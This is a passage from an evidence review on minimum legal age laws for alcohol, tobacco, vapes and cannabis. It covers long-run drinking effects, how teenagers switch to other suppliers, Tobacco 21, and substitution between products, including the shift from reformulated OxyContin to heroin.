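*Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* describes a study of 21- to 25-year-olds in which college students who had been high school seniors in states with a drinking age of 18 drank more than those from states with a drinking age of 21. People of the same age who had not gone to college showed the same difference. If young people made up for lost drinking after 21, those from the age-21 states would have drunk more.

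The gap in drinking may last into people's thirties. Kaestner and Yarnoff (2009), in *Long Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws*, studied Americans born between 1960 and 1975, whose average age was about 35 when surveyed. Men who could drink legally throughout the ages of 18 to 20 had about 3.5 more drinks a month (18%) than men who never could. They did not drink on more days, but they drank more on the days they did, and the share of days on which they had five or more drinks was 30% higher. Their fatal accidents were also about 10% higher, a result that does not rely on self-reports. The study found no effect on women's drinking or accidents.

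The study's estimates are probably too small. The data gave people's current state, not the state they lived in at 18, and Kaestner and Yarnoff expect that they assigned the right drinking age to 70–80% of the sample. Random errors of this kind pull an estimate towards zero. Among men with no more than a high school education, who move less, the difference was 27–36%, though this could also be because they respond more strongly to the law.

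If early access does raise drinking for life, the jump in drinking at 21 understates the limit's effect. People just over 21 have also spent three years under the limit, so they may already drink less than they would have without it.

*The Persistent Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws on Drinking Patterns* (2013) found a similar change in how people drink. Adults who had grown up with a lower drinking age binged more often and drank moderately less often. This contradicts the hope that legal access at 18 teaches moderation. It also seems at odds with Dee and Evans, whose early drinkers were safer on the road at 22 and 23. Both findings could be true if driving skill comes quickly with practice but drinking habits persist, though nobody seems to have tested that directly.

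The longest follow-up comes from Finland, which lowered its drinking age from 21 to 18 on 1 January 1969. *Minimum legal drinking age and alcohol-attributable morbidity and mortality* (Luukkonen and colleagues, 2023) used national registers to follow everyone born between 1944 and 1954 up to the age of 63. Depending on when they were born, these people had gained legal access to alcohol at ages from 18 to 21. According to *Associations of minimum legal drinking age law with later-life alcohol use* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), the groups that had to wait until 21 had less illness and fewer deaths from alcohol than those that could buy it at 18.

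When Finland lowered its drinking age in 1969, it also allowed far more places to sell alcohol, especially in the countryside, where there had been few or none. All the age groups lived through that expansion, but the younger ones did so at an earlier age, which may account for some of the difference between the groups. In *The long-term effects of increased alcohol availability on mortality*, Salokangas used data on people's distance from alcohol outlets and still found that the lower drinking age increased later alcohol-related deaths among those who were 18 or 19 at the time.

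In the newest American study, Li and colleagues grouped the states by whether and how their legal drinking age for beer changed between 1970 and 1988, then compared their drinking and deaths in 1999–2021. The states that had stayed at 21 ranked in the middle on drinking, though they should have ranked best if a low age limit did lasting damage.

| Age for beer, 1970–1988 | States | Adults who drank in the past month | Drinks per person a year | Alcohol-related injury deaths per 100,000 aged 30 and over |
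|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose from 18 or 19 to 21 | 14 | 51.1% | 463 | 4.30 |
| Fell, then rose to 21 | 25 | 55.2% | 512 | 3.93 |
| Stayed at 21 | 12 | 53.2% | 484 | 3.87 |

Among the states and the District of Columbia, those with the least drinking had the most deaths from alcohol-related injuries, and the three groups did not differ significantly in alcohol-related deaths overall. These figures are statewide averages, so they include people who grew up elsewhere or were too young for the old laws to affect them. They also reflect every other difference between the states. Studies that follow people according to the drinking age they actually faced deserve more weight, but there are few of them. Most of the shorter-run research is also American. Of the 35 studies of drinking and purchasing that *Examining the Intended and Unintended Impacts* reviewed, 29 came from the United States and only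 one each from Belgium and the Netherlands.

### The Amethyst Initiative and drinking out of sight

In 2008, American college presidents issued a statement, the Amethyst Initiative, calling for a new debate on the drinking age of 21. By 2009, 135 had signed it. The campaign group behind it, Choose Responsibility, wanted the age to return to 18. Their central argument, as Carpenter and Dobkin describe it, was that a limit of 21 leads to more dangerous drinking than a lower one would. People who share this view often add that if young people could drink legally, they would at least do so in bars, under some supervision, rather than in cars or at unsupervised parties.

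This combines two claims, that young people binge more because of the limit and that they drink where responsible adults can't see them. Surveys can test the first. According to the Boston University School of Public Health's *New Report on Minimum Drinking Age Makes Strong Case for Existing Laws* (2014), the share of college students who had drunk five or more drinks in one sitting during the previous two weeks fell from 43% in 1988 to 36% in 2011. Among high school seniors it fell from 35% to 22%.

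If the limit had steadily driven young people to binge, we would expect bingeing to have risen. But the fall doesn't show that the limit worked either, because the series starts in 1988, the first year in which every state had the limit. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that the share of seniors who had recently had five or more drinks on one occasion fell from 41% in 1980 to 31% in 1997. These earlier figures help only a little, because campaigns against drunk driving were running in the same period as states were raising the age. *Age, Period, and Cohort Effects in Alcohol Use in the United States* concludes that other things must have contributed, because adolescent drinking kept falling for decades after the last state changed its law.

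The fall was also much smaller among college students (about a sixth) than among seniors (more than a third). A supporter of the initiative could argue that the limit backfires on campus, and that college drinking would have fallen faster without it. Neither the trend nor the older research rules this out. Of 64 analyses of college students in Wagenaar and Toomey's review, only six were of higher quality, and four of those covered a single university. None of the six found a significant effect in either direction.

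Comparisons between people under different limits are better evidence than any trend, and they go against the first claim. High school seniors binged more under a limit of 18, Canada's limit reduces extreme drinking among young men, and Americans who grew up with a lower age binged more as adults. Andrew Plunk, who worked on the 2013 study of adult drinking patterns, warned in WashU's *Lower drinking ages lead to more binge drinking* (2013) against judging the law by college students alone, since it applies to everyone of that age. In Kaestner and Yarnoff's results, men who never went to college seem to benefit most from a higher limit.

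The second claim is harder to check, because a question about how many drinks someone had in the past two weeks doesn't show whether they drank in a bar or a locked dormitory room. Drinking may well have moved out of sight of college staff while falling overall, and the presidents who signed the statement could have been accurately describing what they saw on their own campuses. But a lower age probably wouldn't bring drinking back into view. Wagenaar and Toomey point out that when the limit was lower, teenagers bought most of their alcohol from liquor stores, because it was cheaper than in bars, and drank it in homes, cars and parks.

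## Getting the same product from someone else: tobacco and vape sales laws

In 1992 the US Congress passed the Synar Amendment, which ties some federal grants to each state's enforcement of a ban on selling tobacco to anyone under 18. The ban applies to sellers, but a 16-year-old whom a shop refuses can still get the same cigarettes from an older friend, a parent, a stranger outside the door, a less careful shop or an illegal dealer. There is better evidence on this supplier switching for tobacco than for alcohol, because researchers have regularly surveyed young smokers about where they get their cigarettes.

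### Who supplies teenage smokers

In a national survey of American high school students, the share of under-age smokers who usually bought their cigarettes in a shop fell from 38.7% in 1995 to 23.5% in 1999. Over the same years, the share who usually gave someone else money to buy them rose from 15.8% to 29.9%, and the share who borrowed them stayed at about 30%.

These figures suggest that paying someone else to buy cigarettes replaced buying from shops almost one for one. But they are shares of the teenagers who still smoked, so they would also shift if shop customers quit. Suppose there were 100 smokers in 1995 and 15 of those who used shops had quit by 1999. If the other 85 hadn't changed supplier, 28% of them would use shops and 19% would pay someone else. The share who paid someone else actually rose to 30%, so many smokers must have changed supplier. These figures don't show how many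 others quit.

In group interviews, 68 smokers aged 12 to 19 described how they got cigarettes. They lived in ten Massachusetts communities where shops had refused at least 90% of the young test buyers sent by officials. Most had started on cigarettes taken from their own or a friend's parents. Younger teenagers then asked strangers outside shops to buy for them. In a separate experiment, 32% of 1,285 adult strangers agreed to buy cigarettes for a minor. By 16 or 17, nearly all the smokers interviewed had a friend of 18 who would buy for them. Some parents also bought cigarettes for their children or their children's friends.

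Others still used shops, usually because they knew the clerk. Several described clerks who asked for identification only because a security camera was recording, and who accepted a library card. When these smokers ran out of cigarettes, it was usually because they lacked money or transport. But school staff had picked them because they smoked, so the interviews left out any teenagers whom the law had deterred from smoking.

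Both sides of the later dispute had a theory about where the cigarettes shared between friends come from. If the friend is also under age and bought the pack in a shop, stricter shops will reduce borrowing too. If the friend is 18, or a parent supplies the cigarettes, stricter shops make no difference. Heavier smokers are the most likely both to buy their own cigarettes and to give them to others, which suggests that at least some borrowed cigarettes were first sold illegally in shops.

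### Stricter shops, unchanged smoking

In a two-year study published in 1997, Rigotti and colleagues compared three Massachusetts communities that enforced their tobacco sales laws with three similar ones that did not. Every six months they sent minors to try to buy cigarettes from every tobacco retailer. At the start, 68% of the 487 retailers sold to them. By the end, 82% of retailers in the enforcing communities refused to sell to them, compared with 45% in the others.

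In three annual surveys of a total of 22,021 students, those under 18 reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco and no decline in its use, and the two groups of communities did not differ on either measure. The Institute of Medicine's *Evidence on the Effects of Youth Access Restrictions* (2015), a review by a committee that advised on raising the tobacco age, describes an increase in smoking in the enforcing communities. This result counted against federal policy, because the enforcing communities had already met the Synar Amendment's goal of cutting illegal sales to under 20% of attempts.

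*Youth access interventions do not affect youth smoking* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) pooled five controlled studies of programmes to stop shops selling tobacco to minors. The programmes' estimated effect was a 1.5-point fall in the percentage of teenagers who had smoked in the past month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 6.0-point fall to a 2.9-point rise. Smoking was no lower in places where more shops complied, and there was no sign of a threshold above which compliance began to matter. Fichtenberg and Glantz recommended that tobacco-control campaigners abandon such programmes. Glantz's explanation, in HealthDay's *Study faults laws barring tobacco sales to minors*, was that beginners smoke so little that a few cigarettes from friends are enough to start them off.

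That explanation is plausible, but the pooled figure is too imprecise to justify the recommendation. If a quarter of teenagers smoked, a 6-point fall would cut smoking by about a quarter, so the interval includes both a large success and a small harm. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York noted in a critical summary that Fichtenberg and Glantz searched only one database, did not assess the quality of the studies, and combined quite different programmes. As Fichtenberg and Glantz acknowledged, their standard errors were also probably too small, so the true uncertainty is probably even larger.

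### How much compliance is enough

Joseph DiFranza, a tobacco researcher at the University of Massachusetts, replied that most of the failed programmes had never cut off the supply. In a town with 50 shops, 82% compliance leaves nine that still sell to minors, and young smokers tell each other which ones. At 96% compliance, there would be two. A smoker needs only one willing shop, so under this compliance-threshold argument supply might hardly change while compliance rises from 45% to 82%, then shrink quickly as the last few sellers stop.

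Official compliance rates also overstate how hard it is for minors to buy cigarettes. Test buyers are usually non-smokers and strangers to the shop, while young smokers go where they know the clerk. In the Massachusetts interviews, smokers under 18 rated how often shops refused them between "hardly ever" and "sometimes", although official refusal rates were above 90%. In an English programme, shops refused every test buyer, all of whom were under 13, yet 95% of young smokers in the same community reported buying cigarettes from shops at least once a week.

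In 2012 DiFranza sorted enforcement programmes by whether they had disrupted sales to minors. Youth smoking fell after all 19 programmes that had done so. The Institute of Medicine mentions the failure to separate programmes this way as a possible reason why earlier reviews found no effect. But the sorting is partly circular, because DiFranza accepted a fall in the number of teenagers who reported buying cigarettes as one sign of disruption. That number would also fall if teenagers smoked less because prices rose or cigarettes went out of fashion, so some programmes may have been counted as disrupting sales because smoking had fallen.

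A few individual studies are more convincing than the count. In Minnesota, researchers randomly assigned one community in each of seven pairs to a campaign to pass and enforce local sales laws. Daily smoking among 8th and 10th graders (roughly 13 to 16 years old) ended up 28% lower in the campaign communities than in the others.

On the Central Coast of New South Wales, Australia, test purchases and $1,000 fines kept illegal sales below 5% for years, and youth smoking fell from 26% in 1993 to 13% in 2002. Smoking fell first among the youngest teenagers, and fell among older ones only as the children who had never started grew up. If that pattern is general, a two-year study of high school students would miss most of the effect. But the programme was not randomly assigned, and youth smoking fell in many places in those years.

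DiFranza, Savageau and Fletcher (2009) ran the largest test in the United States, *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking*. They linked a 2003 survey of 16,244 10th graders to how well stores in each student's state complied with those laws. Each extra percentage point of compliance went with 2% lower odds of daily smoking (the share who smoke daily divided by the share who don't). Compliance had risen by about ten points since 1997, and they attributed a cut of about 21% in the odds to that rise and a 47% cut to higher prices.

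DiFranza and colleagues found no significant effect on whether teenagers had ever tried smoking. They had expected this, since only about 1% of young people buy their first cigarette. The study cannot settle the threshold question because its model assumes every point of compliance has the same effect. States where people dislike smoking might also both enforce the law better and have fewer teenage smokers. The compliance result did not change when they allowed for prices, a rough indicator of such attitudes, but that is only a partial check.

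Age explains some of the conflict between studies. When Texas tightened enforcement, the share of middle school students who could get tobacco commercially fell by two-thirds and their tobacco use fell by 31%. Neither changed among high school students. In Oregon, 11th graders relied more on friends and family where shops were stricter, but 8th graders relied on them less. The Institute of Medicine suggests that younger students mostly know other minors, so stricter shops cut off their friends' supply as well.

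Finland had a similar experience over a longer period. It raised its age limit from 16 to 18 in 1995 with no immediate effect on smoking. After it began requiring retailers in 2000 to have a plan for preventing sales to minors, smoking fell among 14- and 16-year-olds but not among those aged 18 and over. Purchases from shops fell, and supply from friends, relatives and strangers rose. So teenagers switched supplier, but not enough to replace everything the shops had sold them.

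This is roughly how the Institute of Medicine reads the literature. Only about half of under-age users report getting tobacco from shops, so even perfect compliance would leave the other half of the supply in place. The committee concluded that friends and family only partly replace the lost shop sales, least of all for the youngest, and that the size of the effect on smoking is "highly uncertain". *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* also found the evidence inconclusive, based on five reviews. Any benefit seems to depend on strong enforcement, though nobody has shown where any threshold lies.

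### Moving the limit from 18 to 21

If the remaining supply comes from friends, a government can try to punish the young people involved. By 2015, most American states had laws against minors buying, using or possessing tobacco. Police rarely enforced these laws, and one study found that police were more likely to cite Black and Hispanic students than white ones. A government can also target the suppliers by raising the age limit to 21, which, as with alcohol, should remove most legal buyers from schools. In one unpublished survey of high school students, 90% of the adults who bought tobacco for minors were under 21.

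The Institute of Medicine's *The Effect on Tobacco Use of Raising the Minimum Age* (2015) used this reasoning to estimate how much each new age limit would reduce the rate at which people start smoking. The committee counted people as having started once they had smoked 100 cigarettes.

| Age group | Limit of 19 | Limit of 21 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 15–17 | 10% | 25% | 30% |
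| 18 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 19–20 | – | 15% | 20% |
| 21–24 | – | – | 5% |

The committee reached these figures by discussion, not measurement. The largest predicted gain is among 15- to 17-year-olds, whom the old limit of 18 already covered. Going beyond 21 would add little for them because a limit of 21 already removes most suppliers of school age. In the committee's model, about 30,000 of every 100,000 people would become smokers by the age of 40 under the old limit. A limit of 21 would stop 3,000 of them from ever starting and delay another 600. So a sixth of the people affected would only start later, but that share follows from the committee's assumption that any rebound would be small and last two years.

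Needham, Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005 while neighbouring towns kept theirs at 18, which allowed an early test of the higher limit. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13% to 7% in Needham and from 15% to 12% in the comparison communities. Alcohol use showed no such difference, which makes it less likely that Needham's teenagers were just becoming more cautious overall.

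After Needham raised its smoking age, the share buying cigarettes in shops fell from 18.4% to 11.6%, compared with a fall from 19.4% to 19% nearby, according to The Week's *Raising the smoking age cuts down on teen tobacco use, study says*. These must be shares of smokers, since only 13% of Needham's students smoked. Roughly four in five young smokers in both places were therefore already getting cigarettes some other way, so fewer shop purchases alone could hardly explain why smoking fell by almost half. If the law caused the fall, it probably did so partly by cutting off the supply from older friends. However, the surveys cover only one town that raised the age, and they began after the change, so they can't show whether smoking in Needham was already following a different trend.

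### What surveys and sales show about the limit of 21

Hawaii and California raised their age limits to 21 in 2016, and 16 states had done so by December 2019. *Estimating the Effects of Tobacco-21 on Youth Tobacco Use and Sales* (Abouk, 2024) compared changes in these states with changes in the others (a difference-in-differences design), using a national school survey and shop scanner data from 2012 to 2019. It reports sizeable falls in smoking and vaping among 12th graders, who are mostly 17 or 18, and more frequent ID checks.

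The evidence is better for adults just below the new limit. *Beyond Tobacco Prevention* (2026) summarises work by Hansen and colleagues, who found significant falls in smoking and daily smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds. There was no sign that more people quit, so the fall probably came from fewer people starting. They also found declines among high school students aged 18 and over, with some spillover to younger students.

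The evidence is weakest for the age group that the Institute of Medicine expected to gain most. *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, a systematic review, rates the evidence as moderate for 18- to 20-year-olds and low for 11- to 17-year-olds, and found no study at low risk of bias. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the evidence base*, note that the earlier pooled estimate showed a reduction in youth smoking that was not statistically significant. The drinking-age results were similar, with much clearer effects on 18- to 20-year-olds than any benefit to 16- and 17-year-olds. The argument about cutting off older friends may still be right, but the data don't yet confirm it.

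Sales records show larger effects than the surveys of young people suggest. *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law* reports that monthly cigarette sales fell by 13.1% in California and 18.2% in Hawaii, compared with western states without such a law. People aged 18 to 20 make up only about one in twenty American adults, so even if they had all smoked as much as older adults and then all stopped buying, total sales would have fallen by about 5%.

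Some of the remainder could be cigarettes they had been buying for minors, but it could also reflect other state policies or smokers who moved to sellers the data did not cover. In Abouk's results, cigarette sales fell by 12.4% and e-cigarette sales by 69.3% in the quarter of counties with the largest share of people under 21. The concentration in young counties makes it more believable that the age limit reduced sales. But scanner data do not identify the buyer, so none of these percentages estimates how far youth use fell.

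Congress raised the minimum age for tobacco sales to 21 nationwide on 20 December 2019 (Marynak, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020, *State and Territorial Laws Prohibiting Sales of Tobacco Products*). That left no state with a lower federal limit for comparison, and the Covid-19 pandemic closed schools about three months later. Fewer young people reported easy access to cigarettes after the change, but that could also be because they saw less of their friends.

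Comparing countries helps a little. *Trends in E-Cigarette and Tobacco Cigarette Purchasing Behaviors by Youth* gives the share of young people who had smoked or vaped in the past 30 days.

| Country | Smoked, 2017 | Smoked, 2022 | Vaped, 2017 | Vaped, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11% | 3% | 11% | 15% |
| Canada | 11% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| England | 16% | 21% | 9% | 24% |

The United States had the largest fall in smoking and the smallest rise in vaping, as expected if the higher limit helped. But vaping rose there even though the limit of 21 also covers vapes. The three countries have different taxes, products and advertising rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an age limit, and the American trend began before the federal change.

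### Youth use and the size of the illegal market

Most suppliers described so far sell legal cigarettes. The shop clerk who accepts a library card as proof of age breaks the law, but the pack is taxed and labelled. Illegal dealers sell products that no authorised shop stocks, or smuggled, untaxed cigarettes. They have no licence to lose, so they have less reason to check a buyer's age.

Australia has an illegal trade in both vapes and cigarettes. Since 2024 it has allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes, which restricts adults as well as minors, and it taxes cigarettes so heavily that smuggled packs are far cheaper than legal ones. Unlike an age limit alone, these rules give adults reasons to buy from illegal dealers, and adults' spending can help keep those dealers in business for teenagers to buy from.

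Such a market can grow while smoking or vaping by minors falls, although people often cite its growth as evidence that more minors are smoking or vaping. In an invented country, adults smoke 1,000 packs a week and minors smoke 20. Illegal dealers initially supply 100 of the adults' packs and 5 of the minors'. A tax rise then pushes adults towards the dealers, who now sell them 400 packs. Minors cut down to 12 packs, of which 9 come from dealers. The illegal market has almost quadrupled, from 105 packs to 409, while smoking by minors has fallen by 40%.

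A government that counted only young smokers would also miss the rise in dealers' share of the minors' cigarettes from a quarter to three-quarters. Judging the Australian rules therefore requires school surveys that ask whether pupils vape or smoke and who supplies them. Customs seizures and estimates of lost tax mostly reflect adults' purchases.

A new law in the United Kingdom bans the sale of tobacco to anyone born from 2009 onwards, for life, which in effect raises the legal age by one year every year. At the start of 2030 the youngest legal buyer will be 21. If the Institute of Medicine's estimates are roughly right, most of the benefit to school-age children will have come by then, and later increases would mainly affect adults.

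Nobody covered by the law will ever be old enough to buy legally, so those who put off smoking will no longer have a legal age at which they would usually start. But they will grow older and earn more. If many of them want to smoke, they will be much better customers for illegal dealers than 16-year-olds are, and the law will become more like a prohibition for a growing share of the population. The oldest turn 18 in January 2027, and until then the old limit of 18 already bars them from buying.

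## Switching to a different product: cannabis, cigarettes and heroin

A teenager who can't get beer or cigarettes from any supplier may switch to another product, which could be less harmful or far more harmful. Researchers can easily miss this switch. A survey about smoking will pick up a cigarette that came from a friend, but it won't pick up a switch to cannabis unless it includes questions about cannabis.

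Economists call two products substitutes if people use more of one when the other becomes harder to get, and complements if they use less. We can't tell from theory alone which a given pair will be. Suppose a student has $20 a week and spends $8 on four beers at $2 each and $12 on cannabis. The drinking age then goes up, and an older friend who buys the beer charges $4 a can. If the student cuts down to one beer, $16 is left for cannabis, so cannabis use rises. If the student still drinks three, only $8 is left and cannabis use falls. At two beers, cannabis use stays the same. Researchers need data to find out whether most students would buy more or fewer than two.

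Products can be linked by being used together, as well as by money. More than 75% of cannabis users also drink in the same 30 days, and two-thirds of people who use both do so on the same occasion, according to Pacula, Smart and colleagues (2022), in *Relationships of Cannabis Policy Liberalization With Alcohol Use and Co-Use With Cannabis*. Someone who smokes cannabis only at parties with alcohol will use less of it if the parties stop. A law can also change attitudes to products it doesn't mention.

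### Alcohol and cannabis

American states raised their drinking ages at different times, so researchers could also check whether teenagers who lost legal access to alcohol used more cannabis. DiNardo and Lemieux's *Alcohol, Marijuana, and American Youth* (1992 working paper, published in a journal in 2001) used a survey of high school seniors in 43 states from 1980 to 1989. The survey asked whether students had used each drug in the past 30 days (Reason, *Going to Pot*, 1993). Where the drinking age went up, fewer seniors drank and more used cannabis. The rise in cannabis use was almost as large as the fall in drinking.

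DiNardo and Lemieux then used an economic model to separate two effects of a higher drinking age. Seniors who drank less alcohol used more cannabis in its place. But for a given amount of drinking, a higher drinking age went with less cannabis use, perhaps because the law encouraged disapproval of drugs in general. Substitution was much the larger effect. These estimates depend on the model, because researchers can't observe a change in the drinking age that leaves drinking unchanged.

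They also found less drinking in states with lighter penalties for cannabis possession, which again suggests substitution. Pacula and colleagues point out that the samples in the survey, Monitoring the Future, don't represent every state. This is a weakness because DiNardo and Lemieux relied on comparisons between states.

A later study, *The effect of alcohol availability on marijuana use* (Crost and Guerrero, 2012), avoided comparing states by looking at people around their 21st birthday. It found that drinking rises at 21 and cannabis use drops sharply, with more substitution among women than men. Turning 21 changes a person's access to alcohol but not the law or public attitudes around it, so the drop in cannabis use should reflect substitution without the disapproval effect. It could also partly reflect where people spend their evenings, since at 21 they can go to bars.

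Yörük and Yörük (2011) got the opposite result from a different survey, which has interviewed the same Americans repeatedly since 1997. They reported that cannabis use rose sharply at 21, as it would if alcohol and cannabis were complements. Crost and Rees (2013), in *The minimum legal drinking age and marijuana use*, found that they got this result because their analysis had accidentally included only people who had used cannabis since their previous interview.

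An invented example shows how that can reverse a result. Forty of 100 people aged 20 have used cannabis since their last interview, 20 of them in the past month. A year later, 30 have used it since their last interview, 18 of them in the past month. Past-month use has fallen from 20% to 18% among all 100 people. But it has risen from 50% to 60% among those who have used cannabis since their last interview, because the people who stopped have dropped out of that sample.

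When Crost and Rees included everyone aged 19 to 22, they found no evidence that alcohol and cannabis are complements. Yörük and Yoruk (2013), in *The impact of minimum legal drinking age laws on alcohol consumption*, redid their own analysis with the full sample and agreed that the effect on cannabis was smaller and often not statistically significant. This removes a result that contradicted Crost and Guerrero's, but it doesn't confirm theirs, because it doesn't show that people substitute one drug for the other.

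*An Update on the Substitution between Alcohol and Marijuana* (Kisty, 2021), a student paper, is a weaker challenge. It repeated Crost and Guerrero's analysis with public survey data and found no significant effect on cannabis use. The analysis compares people on either side of a birthday, so it needs exact ages. If the public data give age only in whole years, the analysis is much less able to detect a drop.

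All these studies rely on what people admit to using. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* instead uses drug tests of 7,191 drivers who had been killed. At 21, drivers were 24% less likely to test positive for cannabis alone, but the margin of error ran from 47% less likely to 10% more likely.

The paper's figures by age can also be read another way. Between the ages of 20 and 21, the share of killed drivers with only cannabis in their system fell from 6.7% to 5.2%, while the share with both cannabis and alcohol rose from 6.9% to 8.7%. The share with any cannabis hardly changed, from 13.6% to 13.9%. In this group, legal access to alcohol seems to have led more cannabis users to drink as well, without much change in how many people used cannabis. But drinking makes a fatal crash more likely, so a rise in drunk driving at 21 would change the mix of killed drivers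 even if nobody's cannabis use changed.

Pacula and colleagues examined the reverse case, reviewing 23 studies of what happened to drinking after American states or Canadian provinces loosened their cannabis laws. Drinking rose in some studies, fell in others and didn't change in the rest. Several of the studies that found less drinking found no change in cannabis use, and people can't have replaced alcohol with cannabis if they weren't using more cannabis. Any claim that a law made people switch products can be checked the same way, by seeing whether use of the product it regulates changed. The drinking-age studies pass this check, since drinking changed when the age limit did.

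Quebec raised its age limit for cannabis from 18 to 21 in January 2020, while the other nine provinces kept theirs at 18 or 19. *Changes in Youth Cannabis Use* (Nguyen and Mital, 2022) reports that cannabis use among 18- to 20-year-olds then rose by 16.4 percentage points less in Quebec than elsewhere. Use among 15- to 17-year-olds did not change significantly. The survey covered cannabis from any source, so Nguyen and Mital conclude that any shift to illegal dealers was much smaller than the fall in legal use.

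The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Only 134 of the 1,005 respondents lived in Quebec, and they were spread over six surveys, only one of which came after the change. If they were spread evenly, the figure for 18- to 20-year-olds after the change comes from about a dozen people. The study also did not measure drinking, so it could not detect a switch to alcohol, which 18-year-olds in Quebec can buy legally.

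### Vapes and cigarettes

Before the federal government set a national age limit for vapes, many American states banned their sale to minors. These bans should reduce smoking if vaping leads teenagers to cigarettes, but increase it if some teenagers vape instead of smoking.

*How do Electronic Cigarettes affect Adolescent Smoking?* (Friedman, 2015) used synthetic control to compare states with and without bans on selling e-cigarettes to minors, and estimated that the bans raised recent smoking among teenagers by 1.0 percentage point. The published version put the effect at 0.9 points, which offset 70% of the roughly 1.3-point decline that the earlier trend implied over two years. Smoking still fell in states with bans, but only by about 0.4 points.

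In a separate study, Pesko and colleagues (2016) put the increase at 0.8 points. UCSF (2016), a commentary from the tobacco research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, called that paper reasonably done but stressed that smoking was still falling overall. A summary of both studies from the American Society of Health Economists (ASHEcon) notes that the results show substitution only if the bans made vapes harder for teenagers to get.

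By contrast, Abouk and Adams (2017), in *Bans on electronic cigarette sales to minors and smoking among high school students*, found that the bans reduced smoking among high school seniors. The bans seem to have reduced vaping too, which suggests that the two products are complements.

The ages studied may explain some of the conflict. Friedman's estimate covers everyone from 12 to 17, whereas many seniors turn 18 during the school year, after which the ban no longer applies to them. But that wouldn't obviously turn a rise into a fall. These effects are also about one percentage point, measured against a steep decline in smoking, so a small error in the assumed trend could produce either result. The studies cover years when teenage vaping was much less common than it later became, and vapes have changed since.

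By 2019, 27.5% of American high school students vaped (Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026, *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults*). Several states responded by restricting fruit, sweet and other flavours for adults as well as minors. Tobacco-flavoured vapes stay legal.

*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares six states that restricted flavours with states that did not, using 2019 as the starting point. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

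| Group | Year | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school students | 2021 | −1.9 | +1.8* |
| High school students | 2023 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
| Ages 18–24 | 2021 | −4.4 | +3.7* |
| Ages 18–24 | 2022 | −6.7* | +2.7* |
| Ages 18–24 | 2023 | −6.0 | +3.2* |
| Ages 25 and over | 2023 | −1.2* | +0.6 |

Between 2019 and 2023, smoking among 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 12.1% to 6.3% in the comparison states and from 6.7% to 3.8% in the states with restrictions. The smaller fall in the states with restrictions, 2.9 points against 5.8, suggests that some people moved from vapes to cigarettes. The restrictions appear to have kept about 3% of young adults smoking, but this depends heavily on how one reads the trend.

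Smoking fell by 48% in the comparison states, though, and by 43% in the restricted states. If it had also fallen by 48% in the restricted states, their rate would have been 3.5%, only 0.3 percentage points below the actual figure. States that start with half as much smoking can't easily match a large percentage-point fall, so comparing proportional falls is at least as reasonable. Cheng and colleagues found no clear difference in trends before the restrictions, but this doesn't show which comparison is right. The estimated effect on vaping is about the same either way.

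A larger survey suggests that some young adults switch from vaping to smoking when vapes are restricted. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29 in which state restrictions were associated with a 3.6-percentage-point fall in daily vaping and a 2.2-point rise in daily smoking. With these changes, total harm rises if daily smoking is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as daily vaping. Cigarettes are much more harmful than vapes, so a restriction with these effects would do more harm than good in this age group, at least in the short run.

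Flavour bans could still help later if fewer people start vaping. Lin and colleagues followed people who had never vaped and found that the bans cut the share of 18- to 24-year-olds who started by 6.05 percentage points, from 10.9% before the bans. The margin of error runs from 0.9 to 11.2 points, and the researchers did not check whether those who didn't vape took up cigarettes. They found no effect among 12- to 17-year-olds. The 2026 review suggests that this group was probably already buying illegally, since the national minimum age is 21. Shops that ignore the age limit may also ignore a flavour ban.

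Other research is mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite studies of local restrictions in Minnesota and Massachusetts that found less vaping and less smoking. *The impacts of e‐cigarette flavours*, an overview of systematic reviews, found inconclusive evidence on whether flavours affect cigarette uptake. It also reports that sales of vapes not covered by the restrictions rose.

### OxyContin and heroin

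The clearest case of people moving to a more dangerous product involves OxyContin and has little to do with minors. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone slowly over many hours. People who misused it often crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients could still get the drug, but people who misused it lost the form they wanted.

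The new OxyContin pill replaced the old one everywhere in the United States at once, so no state could serve as an untouched comparison. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010, since the new pill should have a larger effect where misuse was more common. Misuse fell most where it had been most common, and heroin deaths rose most in the same states, starting soon after the change. Alpert and colleagues attribute up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill.

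Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing, using statistical tests that look for a sudden change in a trend. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. The increase was larger in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They found no fall in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, because each death that the reformulated pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

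The two studies support each other because a rival explanation would have to fit both results. A nationwide increase in the heroin supply, for example, could explain the timing but not why deaths rose most where people had misused OxyContin. But dealers may have expanded fastest in those same places for other reasons.

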